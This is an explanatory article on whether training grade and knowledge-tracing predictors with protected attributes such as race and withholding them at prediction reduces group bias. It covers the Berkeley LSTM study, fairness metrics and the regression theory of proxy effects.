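# Does Training with Protected Attributes and Predicting Without Them Reduce Group Bias in Sequence Predictors?

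## The strategy, the hypothesis behind it and how group bias is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether models that make predictions about people treat social groups differently, and how to change those that do. Much of the work concerns protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race or gender, for which unequal treatment is restricted or contested. A developer can leave such an attribute out of a model, include it, or supply it during training and remove it when the model makes predictions. The third strategy, withholding at prediction, rests on a hypothesis about what a neural network does with the attribute during training. Jiang and Pardos (2021) proposed the hypothesis in *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction* for a model that predicts university grades, where the strategy performed poorly.

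### One student, four designs

Suppose a student at the University of California, Berkeley, has just enrolled in statistics, and a model has to predict her grade. The university records her race as Chicano/Latino. In her first semester, she earned an A in calculus and a B in chemistry. In her second, she earned a B in physics and a pass in a writing course.

The model receives the student's record as zeros and ones. One-hot coding turns a category with eight possible values, for example, into a list of eight numbers, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0 everywhere else. Jiang and Pardos give every course a block of positions, one for each letter grade plus one each for "pass" and "no pass", and join the blocks of all courses into one vector per semester. The student's calculus block has a 1 in the position for A, and the blocks for courses she never took contain only zeros. Another vector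 marks the courses she is taking now. If the model also receives race, a one-hot list of racial categories follows the grades.

The network's first layer converts these sparse lists into embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent the inputs. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the prediction. If race is an input, it has its own adjustable numbers, which the network combines with those from the grades.

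A sequence predictor reads an ordered history and predicts either what comes next or a label for the whole sequence. Examples include predicting grades and knowledge tracing. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge tracing as using a student's answers so far to predict whether they will answer the next exercise correctly. Adaptive learning software uses these predictions to choose what a student practises and when practice stops.

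The Berkeley model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads the record one semester at a time. After each semester it updates its hidden state, a vector that carries forward what the network has read so far. An LSTM also keeps a second, longer-lasting memory vector, which it controls through "gates", sets of trained weights whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. One gate determines how much of the old memory is kept, another how much of the new semester is added, and a third how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. The B in chemistry can therefore still affect a prediction several semesters later. A final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible grade. Ordinary training lets the hidden state carry any information that improves the prediction, so nothing keeps academic information separate from group information.

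For the Chicano/Latino student, the four designs differ in where her race enters.

| Design | In training | At prediction | Name in Jiang and Pardos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Grades and courses | Grades and courses | "default" |
| Aware | Grades, courses and race | Grades, courses and race | "race (feature)" |
| Withholding at prediction | Grades, courses and race | Grades and courses | "infer-rmv" |
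| Attribute only in the training objective | Grades and courses as inputs; race helps to compute the error that training reduces | Grades and courses | "adversarial" |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because both use race in training but not in prediction. In adversarial training, the example in the bottom row, a second network is trained to predict race from the hidden states, and the grade predictor is penalized when the second network predicts race correctly. The grade predictor never takes race as an input. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley use the term "disparate learning processes" for methods that use the protected attribute in the learning algorithm, through a penalty, a constraint or data preparation, but produce a predictor that does not take it as input.

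Withholding a protected attribute at prediction leaves the model with an empty input. Researchers study the general problem as "privileged information", meaning data available in training but not afterwards, such as a biopsy result that helps to train an image classifier. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, point out that a predictor trained with the extra input cannot be used directly. Some rule has to convert it into a predictor that works without that input, and a bad rule can lose everything learned from the extra data. Their analysis does not address fairness, but the same point applies. For example, race can be withheld by setting its inputs to zero or by averaging the predictions over all possible races, and the two methods can give the same student different predictions. Jiang and Pardos say only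 that the model receives the historical grades at this stage.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

The unaware design is the simplest of the four, and policymakers keep proposing it, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021). Its weakness is that other features, called proxies, can reveal the missing attribute, as a ZIP code or surname can indicate race. Even weak proxies can do this when a model combines many of them. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan), gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States at the time of writing. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such signals, which together allow a fairly accurate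 guess. Deleting the gender column then changes little, because a flexible model can reconstruct it from the remaining features.

The grades in a student's course history also carry some information about race, even if the history includes neither race nor ZIP code. At Berkeley, 55 to 65 percent of the letter grades of White, Asian and international students were in the A range, compared with 35 to 55 percent for Chicano/Latino, African American, Native American and Pacific Islander students.

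How much harm a proxy does depends on the model's other inputs. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* simulates 5,000 people whose outcome depends on an ability score and, modestly, on group membership. A third variable, comparable to a ZIP code in a segregated city, reflects both. An aware model with all three inputs predicts an average chance of success 10.5 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, which matches the true gap. A model with only the proxy predicts a gap of 14.7 points. This second model lacks the ability score as well as the group column, though the text attributes the wider gap to deleting the attribute. By the simulation's formulas, a model that lost only the group column would show a gap of about 4 points. Deleting the attribute alone would therefore have shrunk the gap here without closing it, and the overshoot arises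 because the proxy also stands in for the missing ability score.

The proxy effect is the part of a permitted feature's weight that comes from the feature standing in for the protected attribute. For example, a ZIP code may predict loan repayment partly because of local employment, which matters within every group, and partly because it correlates with the borrower's race. Only the second part is a proxy effect. A model trained without the protected attribute cannot separate the two.

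### The hypothesis and its two claims

The strategy is to give the model race as a separate input during training and withhold it at prediction. With race available during training, the model does not have to use grades as a proxy for it, and the developer can later discard the race input along with whatever the model has learned from it. Jiang and Pardos write that the race features "might take away some sensitive attribute-related information from the grade embeddings". The hypothesis is that training with the attribute as a separate input makes the embeddings of a person's history contain less group information, so that predictions from the history alone differ less between groups.

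That sentence contains two claims. The first is that the embeddings contain less information about the attribute than they would have without the extra input. Researchers can test this with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict the attribute from the embeddings. The second is that disparities between groups become smaller. Testing this requires only the network's predictions, the true outcomes and group labels.

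Neither claim guarantees the other. If a past A predicts a future A equally well in every group, and the network has learned exactly this with no proxy effect, a group with more As on record will still receive more predictions of an A. A probe may also guess race better than chance, since grades differ between groups. Conversely, *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) studied networks that a penalty or a preprocessing step had pushed towards equal rates of positive predictions, without access to the attribute at prediction time. Those networks reached equal rates by separating the groups in their last layer, so group information stayed easy to find in the representation even though the disparity fell.

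The strategy could therefore reduce three distinct things: the proxy effect, the group information in the embeddings, and the disparities in the predictions. The regression argument for the strategy concerns proxy effects, but users of a grade predictor will mostly care about disparities.

### Measuring disparities

Most measures start from a yes-or-no prediction. Jiang and Pardos predict whether a student will earn a grade in the A range, as happened in about 56 percent of enrollments. The following example shows results from such a predictor for two invented groups of 100 students each.

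| | Earned an A, predicted A | Earned an A, predicted lower | Earned lower, predicted A | Earned lower, predicted lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 48 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Group 2 | 32 | 8 | 15 | 45 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the model labels correctly. In Group 1, 60 students earned an A and the model identified 48 of them, so the TPR is 80 percent. In Group 2, it identified 32 out of 40, which is also 80 percent. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of actual negatives that the model labels correctly. It is 30 out of 40 in Group 1 and 45 out of 60 in Group 2, or 75 percent in both. The false positive rate is 100 percent minus the TNR, which is 25 percent in both groups.

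If a college uses predicted grades to open up opportunities, a low TPR means it shuts out capable students. If it uses them to offer tutoring, a low TNR means it overlooks students who need help. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, the condition that TPR and TNR each be the same in every group. Formally, the prediction must be independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome. The invented predictor meets this condition exactly. Real predictors only approximate it, and Jiang and Pardos, who compare seven racial groups, summarize the shortfall by each rate's range (highest group minus lowest) and standard deviation across groups.

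Demographic parity requires positive predictions to be equally common in every group, regardless of the true outcome. The predictions in the same table violate it, because the model predicts an A for 58 students in Group 1 and 47 in Group 2.

The cause is the difference in base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome, which is 60 percent in Group 1 and 40 percent in Group 2. Equal error rates applied to unequal base rates produce unequal numbers of positive predictions. To reach parity, the model would have to predict an A for 11 more students in Group 2. If all 11 had earned lower grades, the group's TNR would drop from 75 to 57 percent. If they included the 8 A students the model had missed, the TPR would rise to 100 percent, but the TNR would still drop to 70. Either change would violate equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on similar grounds,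 because it rules out even a predictor that is always right when base rates differ. It also allows a decision-maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages match.

A further family of measures asks whether a prediction means the same thing in each group. Of the students for whom the model predicts an A, 83 percent earn one in Group 1 (48 of 58) and only 68 percent in Group 2 (32 of 47). This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties it to the error rates in one equation, where p is the base rate and FPR the false positive rate:

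FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives. To raise Group 2's PPV to 83 percent while keeping its TPR at 80 percent, the model would have to cut the group's false positive rate from 25 to about 11 percent.

For models that output a probability, the matching condition is calibration by group, which means that among the people in a group who receive a probability of, say, 70 percent, about 70 percent turn out positive. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a model can be calibrated by group and also have equal average scores across groups, both among actual positives and among actual negatives, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

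Calibration does not ensure equal PPV either, although the Stanford text says it does. Suppose the cutoff is 50 percent and every student above it has a score of either 60 or 90 percent. If 40 of the 50 students above the cutoff in one group have the higher score, 84 percent of the 50 will succeed. If only 10 of 50 have the higher score in the other group, 66 percent will. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the PPVs differ by 18 points. Chouldechova makes the general point that PPV depends on how scores are distributed within each group.

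These conflicts became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again. In data from Broward County, Florida, the two-year rearrest rate was 52 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. According to Stanford MSE 125, a cutoff at the middle of the scale wrongly marked 42 percent of the Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, against 22 percent of the White ones. The PPVs were much closer, at 65 percent for Black defendants and 60 percent for White defendants. The news organization ProPublica had cited the error rates as evidence of bias, while the score's maker, Northpointe, had defended it with the PPVs.

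All the measures that need a yes-or-no prediction depend on where the cutoff lies. ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area), which Gardner and colleagues introduced in education research, does not depend on a single cutoff. A ROC curve plots the TPR against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves, so a value of 0 means that the curves coincide. A plain difference in AUC can miss a disparity when the curves cross, because one group's advantage at some cutoffs offsets the other's at the rest, whereas ABROCA includes both differences in its total.

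Dang and colleagues show how much the measures can differ for a single sequence predictor. They audited an LSTM on answers from Eedi, a mathematics learning platform, and compared pupils eligible for free school meals or similar support, an indicator of poverty, with other pupils. The base rates of correct answers were 53 and 60 percent. At a cutoff of 50 percent, the rates of positive predictions differed by 11.5 points, and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 9 points. ABROCA was only 0.018. These figures are consistent because the two groups' ROC curves nearly coincide, but their scores have different distributions, so a common cutoff falls at a different point on each curve.

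Whether 0.018 is a real difference depends on the amount of data. ABROCA cannot be negative, so random variation can produce a positive value even when the groups' true curves are identical. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated such groups and found a median ABROCA of 0.03 with 1,000 test cases and 0.08 with 100. The Eedi comparison covers more than a million predictions from nearly 6,800 pupils. Dang and colleagues shuffled the group labels among these pupils 200 times, and no shuffle produced an ABROCA as high as the one with the real labels.

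## The direct test: predicting course grades at Berkeley

Jiang and Pardos tested withholding protected attributes at prediction as one of several strategies for making grade predictions fairer. Their data covered 82,309 undergraduates at UC Berkeley and 1.97 million course enrollments between spring 2012 and fall 2019. The data also included each student's race, gender, family income at admission and entry status.

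The racial groups differed greatly in size. Asian, White and international students accounted for 77 percent of enrollments. Chicano/Latino, African American, Native American and Pacific Islander students together accounted for 17 percent, and students who declined to state their race made up the rest. Pacific Islanders were about 0.2 percent of students.

### The model and the test semester

Training the LSTM reduced the cross-entropy, an error that grows as the model gives less probability to the grade the student earned. If the student in statistics earns a B and the model gave that grade a probability of 25 percent, the error is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At 80 percent, the error would be about 0.22. The calculation skips courses she did not take and handles letter grades separately from pass/no-pass grades. The analysis includes only lecture courses with at least 20 enrollments over the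 eight years.

The researchers split the data by time, training on spring 2012 to summer 2018, validating on fall 2018 and testing on fall 2019, with set sizes in a 13:1:1 ratio. This imitates real use, where a university trains a model on past students and applies it to a coming semester. It also means that every reported result covers a single semester.

TPR and TNR both use a cutoff of A−, so a student below it did worse than roughly half of her peers.

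### The strategies

More than 80 percent of Berkeley grades are a B or better, so a model can score well by favoring high grades. To counter this, Jiang and Pardos weighted each enrollment by the inverse of its grade's frequency in the current batch of training examples. If half the grades in a batch were As and 5 percent were Ds, an enrollment that ended in a D would count ten times as much as one that ended in an A. The weighting lowered the overall TPR from 80.12 to 78.39 percent and raised the overall TNR from 73.13 to 74.91 percent. Jiang and Pardos describe these figures as averages over all strategies, but the weighted figures are identical to the unaware model's overall rates, so they may describe that model alone. All the later models, including the unaware one, used the grade weighting.

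Two strategies used race only to decide how much each enrollment counted in training. One, called "equal", weighted enrollments by the inverse of their racial group's share of the data. An enrollment from a group with 0.2 percent of the data counts 150 times as much as one from a group with 30 percent. The other, "grad-rate", weighted enrollments by 1 minus their group's six-year graduation rate, so groups with lower graduation rates counted more. Jiang and Pardos present this as a way to promote equity, meaning better service for historically underserved groups, rather than equal error rates. They also trained a separate model for each group ("alone"), which lowered accuracy for every group.

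In adversarial training, the grade predictor's error became

grade error − α × race-prediction error

where the race-prediction error is that of the second network and α sets its weight.

The remaining strategies used protected attributes as inputs. The aware model received race, and a larger version ("multi") added gender, family income, entry status and the student's major. Withholding at prediction ("infer-rmv") took a model trained with such inputs and deleted them when predicting grades for the test semester. Jiang and Pardos say they deleted "sensitive attributes", in the plural, so it is unclear whether the reported result comes from the race-only model or the larger one.

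### The result of withholding

In the comparison of models with and without the extra attributes, the withheld model had the highest TPR and the lowest TNR in every racial group. It predicted more As in every group, so it missed fewer students who earned an A but also predicted an A for more students who did not. The grade weighting lowers TPR and raises TNR, so it should have worked against this outcome, but it did not prevent it.

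Jiang and Pardos call the result counterintuitive and conclude that the model overestimated students in all groups. They left the strategy out of their summary table because its group fairness and overall accuracy were poor, and reported it only in a chart and a short discussion. Their conference poster lists the strategy but gives no result for it.

A model can overestimate every group without widening the gaps between them. If TPR rose by 5 points and TNR fell by 5 in every group, the ranges across groups would stay the same. But the discussion describes "more extreme patterns" for majority and underrepresented groups, and both this and the reason for leaving the strategy out of the table suggest that the gaps did widen. The printed results do not show by how much, or whether the gaps exceeded those of the aware model.

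The aware and withheld models are the same trained network, run with and without race as an input, so any difference between their predictions comes entirely from the missing input. The most likely explanation for the overestimation is that no student in training had an empty race input, and the network's response to one could raise every prediction at once. The comparison with the unaware model matters more for the hypothesis, but it mixes this effect with any change that training with race made to the grade embeddings.

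### Race as an input and adversarial training

The summary table covers the unaware, aware and adversarial models. All figures below are percentages, except the last two rows, which are in percentage points.

| Group | TPR, unaware | TPR, aware | TPR, adversarial | TNR, unaware | TNR, aware | TNR, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.10 | 82.70 | 80.27 | 70.76 | 67.95 | 71.27 |
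| Asian | 79.67 | 79.99 | 79.37 | 74.76 | 75.09 | 74.61 |
| International | 78.16 | 79.10 | 77.91 | 73.56 | 72.53 | 72.99 |
| Chicano/Latino | 70.31 | 71.72 | 70.79 | 81.01 | 79.84 | 80.03 |
| African American | 72.46 | 71.17 | 72.26 | 78.63 | 81.42 | 79.34 |
| Native American | 78.34 | 80.89 | 77.07 | 77.62 | 78.32 | 77.62 |
| Pacific Islander | 72.58 | 70.97 | 72.58 | 80.23 | 80.23 | 79.07 |
| Range | 9.79 | 11.73 | 9.48 | 10.25 | 13.47 | 8.76 |
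| Standard deviation | 4.02 | 5.14 | 3.80 | 3.75 | 4.89 | 3.45 |

The unaware model's errors already differ by group. It correctly predicts 80 percent of the As that White students earn but only 70 percent of those that Chicano/Latino students earn. For lower grades, it correctly predicts 71 percent for White students and 81 percent for Chicano/Latino students.

Differences in base rates explain part of this pattern. A group's accuracy is the average of its TPR and TNR, weighted by its shares of actual positives and negatives, so the base rate can be calculated from the published figures. By this calculation, about 61 percent of White students' test enrollments ended in the A range, compared with 45 percent for Chicano/Latino students and 42 percent for African American students. Students in a group with more As tend to have stronger records, so more of them lie above any common cutoff. That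 raises the group's TPR and lowers its TNR even if the model uses grades the same way for every group.

Giving the model students' race widened the gaps between groups. The TPR range grew by 1.94 points and the TNR range by 3.22, while overall accuracy rose only from 76.86 to 77.19 percent. Compared with the unaware model, the aware model correctly predicted more of White students' As and fewer of African American students' As. Its TNR fell by 2.8 points for White students and rose by 2.8 for African American students.

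These changes are expected when a model uses race as evidence about a student whose record leaves the grade uncertain. We can estimate from the base rates that the unaware model predicted an A for White students about 18 percentage points more often than for African American students, and the aware model about 22 points more often. The actual difference in how often the two groups earned an A was 19 points.

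Adversarial training produced the smallest ranges in the table, and the paper's abstract describes its results as "by far the fairest results". Compared with the aware model, it reduced the TPR range by 2.25 points and the TNR range by 4.71, a considerable improvement. The unaware model is the more natural baseline because it requires no extra work. Compared with that model, adversarial training reduced the TPR range by 0.31 points and the TNR range by 1.49, leaving about 97 percent of the TPR range and 85 percent of the TNR range. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

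White and Chicano/Latino students were at the two ends of these ranges in both the unaware and adversarial models. The TNR rose by 0.51 points for White students and fell by 0.98 for Chicano/Latino students, so two thirds of the narrowing came from the model getting worse at identifying Chicano/Latino students who earned less than an A. The TPR improved slightly for both groups. The gap in predicted As between White and African American students stayed at about 18 points.

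Reweighting by race did not narrow the ranges. They were 9.98 points for TPR and 10.25 for TNR with graduation-rate weights, almost the same as in the unaware model, and grew to 10.52 and 11.36 with equal weights. Equal weights also lowered accuracy for every group except Pacific Islanders. The table's column of overall results needs some caution because it gives the equally weighted model a TPR of 79.46 percent, which is higher than the rate for any of the seven groups, and the students who declined to state their race are too few to explain the difference. The ranges do not depend on that column.

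### How firm the numbers are

Jiang and Pardos report no confidence intervals and no repeated training runs with different random seeds. For the smallest groups, the percentages give some indication of how uncertain the results are. Each of the five models in the full table has a TPR for Pacific Islanders of 70.97, 72.58 or 79.03 percent. These equal 44, 45 and 49 out of 62, and no smaller denominator produces all three. The TNRs of 79.07, 80.23 and 81.40 percent equal 68, 69 and 70 out of 86.

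Judging from the rounded percentages, the test set probably contained 62 positive and 86 negative Pacific Islander enrollments. With these counts, the unaware model would have labeled 45 positive and 69 negative enrollments correctly, which gives its published accuracy of 77.03 percent. The other four models' accuracies fit equally well. Doubling both numbers would also fit, but only if every count of correct predictions happened to be even. The same method gives 157 positive and 143 negative enrollments for Native American students.

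With 62 positives, a single enrollment moves the TPR by 1.6 points. A conventional 95 percent interval around the unaware model's 72.58 percent runs from about 61 to 84, which is wider than the whole range across groups. Several of the paper's findings about small groups rest on a handful of enrollments:

- Adding race lowered the TPR for Pacific Islanders by one enrollment, from 45 to 44.
- The "noticeable improvement" for Pacific Islanders under equal weights was five more correct predictions out of 148.
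- Graduation-rate weights raised the TNR for Native American students by two enrollments, from 111 to 113 out of 143.

The adversarial gain does not depend on these groups, because larger ones set the ranges, but it is still hard to distinguish from chance. A rate near 80 percent based on 5,000 enrollments has a standard error of almost 0.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because enrollments by the same student are not independent. Testing two models on the same students cancels part of this error. Retraining adds another source of error, because a network that starts from different random weights will give somewhat different predictions, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs. The change of 0.31 points in the TPR range is too small to count as evidence. The change of 1.49 points in the TNR range may be real, but the paper provides no way to tell.

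The same gaps in reporting affect the withholding result, though less severely. TPR rose and TNR fell in all seven groups, which is unlikely to be due to chance in the one test semester. The pattern could still depend on the training run, because each run gives the network different weights for race and so a different response when race is missing.

### What the test leaves open

At this university, deleting the protected attributes from the trained LSTM's input made its predictions worse. The experiment did not test whether training with race removes group information from the grade embeddings, because Jiang and Pardos did not train a probe on them. The embeddings could have lost some of that information while the empty input spoiled the predictions, or they could have kept all of it.

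The researchers also did not try averaging the predictions over all racial categories, which would have avoided giving the network an input it had never seen. If the overestimation had disappeared, deleting the race input would have been the cause. If the averaged predictions had then shown the same gaps as the unaware model's, the embeddings would more likely have been the problem.

Using a single cutoff also limits what we can conclude from the results. Lowering any model's cutoff raises its TPR and lowers its TNR, so we can't tell from the reported pattern whether the withheld model ranked students badly or scored them all too high. ROC curves for each group would distinguish the two. A developer can correct uniformly high scores by moving the cutoff, but a poor ranking would mean that the network had lost information about who was likely to do well.

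### Later tests

The education literature up to late 2026 appears to contain no published replication of the withholding test on an LSTM or another neural sequence predictor. Equivalent experiments may exist under other names in work on health records or recommender systems. *Inside the Black Box* (2023) reports that earlier work on reducing bias in predictions of college success focused on including or excluding sensitive attributes, which compares aware models with unaware ones. For knowledge tracing, Dang and colleagues tested reweighting and adversarial training but not withholding.

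The closest later test uses a simpler model. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, fitted student sequences from three datasets: ASSISTments, an online platform for practising mathematics; Eedi; and OULAD, a dataset on distance learners at the Open University in the United Kingdom. They describe a student at each step by a list of features, z, such as the share of the last ten answers that were correct. Their aware model predicts the next list from the current one:

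next z = Az + a + (G − p) × (Bz + b)

Here G is 1 for students in one group and 0 for the others, and p is the share of students with G = 1. The matrices A and B and the vectors a and b are fitted to the training data. A and a describe how students develop in general, and B and b describe how the groups differ. The researchers withhold the group by setting the whole second term to zero, so two students with the same features receive the same forecast.

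This is a milder way to withhold group membership than the one used at Berkeley. Because the formula uses G − p, setting that term to zero represents a student with the average group value, and the resulting one-step forecast equals the average of the two group-specific forecasts, weighted by group size. In the Berkeley test, a row of zeros in the one-hot code for race represents a student who belongs to no category.

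Hounzinhin and colleagues found that the withheld model behaved almost exactly like an unaware model. The two models had equal one-step errors in every comparison, and they forecast the same gaps when they started from a student's first state and ran for 25 steps without further data. The table shows the difference in average performance between the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data and comparison | Observed gap | Unaware | Aware | Withheld |
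|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, higher- minus lower-performing schools | +0.057 | +0.003 | +0.067 | +0.003 |
| Eedi, financially disadvantaged minus other pupils | −0.085 | −0.007 | −0.079 | −0.007 |
| OULAD, students from deprived areas minus others | −0.048 | −0.003 | −0.051 | −0.003 |
| OULAD, disabled minus other students | −0.025 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.002 |
| OULAD, women minus men | −0.006 | −0.011 | −0.005 | −0.011 |

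The small gaps in the withheld column are not a success for withholding, because the unaware model forecasts them too, and in most of the comparisons the students' actual results diverged much more. In the four comparisons with a clear gap, 91 to 95 percent of the aware model's forecast gap came from the group-specific term, which withholding removes. The unaware model misses the divergence for a similar reason, since group can affect its forecasts only through the students' features.

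The two models' forecasts matched, which also suggests that the features were not strong proxies for the group in these data. If they had been, including the group as a separate input in training should have changed their weights, and the forecasts made with the group withheld should have differed from those of the unaware model. The strategy therefore had little to remove.

The evidence applies only partly to Berkeley. Hounzinhin and colleagues measured gaps in average forecasts, not in TPR or TNR, and their ASSISTments groups are schools sorted by their own results, with no demographic meaning. Their features are also fixed in advance, whereas an LSTM learns its embeddings during training and could, in principle, learn different ones when race is available. An experiment with fixed features cannot test that possibility.

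## What regression theory promises when the attribute is fitted and then averaged out

In the three student datasets, training a linear model with the group and then withholding it at prediction gave the same forecasts as never using it, probably because the students' features were weak proxies. Regression theory shows that when proxies are stronger, fitting the attribute and then giving everyone the same value for it removes the proxy effect, but the gap between groups may shrink or grow.

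### Where the proxy effect comes from

Suppose an outcome y depends on one permitted feature x and one protected attribute a:

y = b₀ + bx + ca + e

Here b is the effect of x among people with the same a, c is the difference between the groups at the same x, and e is random noise unrelated to either. An unaware model fits a straight line to x alone. Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the line with the smallest average squared error, and its slope is

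slope = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, measures how widely x is spread. Now replace y with its formula. The constant b₀ and the noise e have no covariance with x, so they drop out, and the covariance of x with bx is b times Var(x). This leaves

slope = b + c × Cov(x, a) / Var(x)

The second term is the proxy effect, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the groups do equally well at the same x (c = 0) or if x and a are uncorrelated.

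Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, apply this textbook result to discrimination, with education as x, ethnicity as a and salary as y. If employers pay one ethnic group less for the same education, and that group also has less education on average, a model without ethnicity overstates how much education raises salary. The overstated education effect then carries the pay discrimination into the model's predictions.

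For a numerical example, let y be a course mark and x a score for earlier grades, with

y = 60 + 4x − 6a

The two groups are equally large, and x has a mean of 3 in group a = 0 and 1 in group a = 1, with a variance of 1 within each group. Each group mean lies 1 point from the overall mean of 2, which adds 1 to the variance, so Var(x) is 2. Cov(x, a) is −0.5. The unaware slope is therefore 4 + (−6) × (−0.5) / 2, or 5.5, of which 1.5 is the proxy effect. A good earlier record raises the unaware prediction partly because it is evidence of membership in the higher-scoring group.

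### Giving everyone the same value

Fitting an aware model to these data recovers the true formula, with a weight of 4 on x. To average out the attribute, the developer predicts each student's mark once with a = 0 and once with a = 1, then takes the mean of the two. This replaces −6a with −3 for everyone and leaves the weight on x at 4. Setting a = 0 for everyone also leaves that weight at 4.

| Model | Prediction | Mean, a = 0 | Mean, a = 1 | Gap | Overall mean | Squared error beyond noise |
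|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 60 + 4x − 6a | 72 | 58 | 14 | 65 | 0 |
| Unaware | 54 + 5.5x | 70.5 | 59.5 | 11 | 65 | 4.5 |
| Averaged out | 57 + 4x | 69 | 61 | 8 | 65 | 9 |
| a = 0 for everyone | 60 + 4x | 72 | 64 | 8 | 68 | 18 |

Averaging out the attribute shrinks the gap from 11 to 8 points. The remaining 8 points come from the difference of 2 in earlier grades, multiplied by the legitimate weight of 4. Setting a to the same value for everyone cannot reduce them, whichever value is used.

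Averaging out narrows the gap but makes predictions less accurate. The aware model's mean predictions match the groups' true means, 72 and 58. The unaware model misses each mean by 1.5 points, while averaging out misses each by 3, predicting too little for group a = 0 and too much for group a = 1. Averaging out also doubles the unaware model's average squared error beyond the noise, because it removes the proxy effect, which let the unaware model recover part of a real difference between the groups.

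Whether averaging out the attribute improves on the unaware model therefore depends on the measure. It gives a smaller gap between the groups' average predictions but a larger error for each group. The two models do equally well on a third measure, whether students with the same record get the same prediction.

The gap in average predictions has shrunk by more than a quarter, but decisions may not change at all. Both models predict a mark of 65 at x = 2, and both predictions rise with x, so a cutoff of 65 selects the same students under either model. A college that admits the top 20 percent also admits the same students, because both models rank them in the same order.

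With more than one feature, averaging out the attribute can change how students are ranked. Suppose the data also include a ZIP code that makes no difference to marks within either group but helps predict a student's group. The unaware model gives the ZIP code some weight, so it ranks two students with equal grades but different ZIP codes differently. The aware model gives it no weight, because the attribute a already accounts for the group difference, so the two students tie after averaging.

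Setting a = 0 for everyone produces the same gap as averaging out but raises the overall mean by 3 points. With a cutoff of 65 and x normally distributed, the share of students predicted to pass rises from 84 to 96 percent in group a = 0 and from 16 to 40 percent in group a = 1. The higher predictions give more true positives and fewer true negatives in every group, as Jiang and Pardos also found at Berkeley. In the linear case, the direction of the shift depends on which group the developer labels 0. If the labels had been swapped, setting the attribute to zero would have lowered every prediction by 3 points relative to averaging.

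### When removing the proxy effect widens the gap

Let D be the difference between the groups' means of x (here 2), and let R be the share of x's variance that lies between the groups (here half). Substituting these into the slope formula gives the gap in mean predictions, group a = 0 minus group a = 1, for each model:

- Aware: bD − c
- Unaware: bD − cR
- Averaged out: bD

The unaware model thus reproduces the fraction R of the direct group difference c. If x is a poor proxy, R is close to zero, so there is almost nothing for averaging out to remove. If x nearly determines the group, R is close to 1 and the unaware model behaves almost like the aware one.

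The formulas also show that averaging out can either narrow or widen the gap. If the sign of c is reversed, y = 60 + 4x + 6a. Students in group a = 1 still have weaker earlier grades, perhaps because their schools marked more strictly, but they now do 6 points better than other students with the same earlier grades. The true gap is 2 points. The unaware slope falls to 2.5, which gives a gap of 5. Averaging out restores the slope to 4 and widens the gap to 8.

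In this case the proxy effect was helping the group with the weaker records. The unaware model gave earlier grades less weight because they understated what many students could do, and averaging out the attribute restores that weight. The averaged model also predicts 3 points too low for group a = 1, twice the unaware model's error. Someone who averages out an attribute to help a disadvantaged group should therefore check the sign of c first.

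### Unemployment profiling and the case for collecting race

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, developed averaging out for models that set prices or decide eligibility, and other researchers later applied it to pretrial decisions. Laws often prohibit using race, gender and age in such models, but the use of variables that correlate with them, such as ZIP codes and credit scores, is still disputed. Pope and Sydnor argue that a model can keep these correlated variables, be free of proxy effects, and predict at least as accurately as it would if regulators banned them too.

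In the worked example, banning x as well as a would leave a model that predicts 65 for everyone. Its gap would be zero, but its squared error beyond the noise would be 65, compared with 9 for averaging out. Averaging out is therefore far more accurate than banning every contentious variable, but less accurate than the unaware model, which keeps x with its proxy effect intact.

Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US system that uses predictions to decide which people on unemployment benefits receive help finding work. IZA World of Labor's *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* reports that Kentucky's version divides claimants into 20 equal bands by predicted risk and sends the top band to a compulsory training program, then the next band, until the money runs out. Because this rule depends only on rank, adding the same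 amount to every prediction does not change who is sent to training. In a linear model, it therefore makes no difference whether the developer averages out race or sets it to a fixed value. The weights on the other features do matter, because a proxy effect can move a claimant into a higher band.

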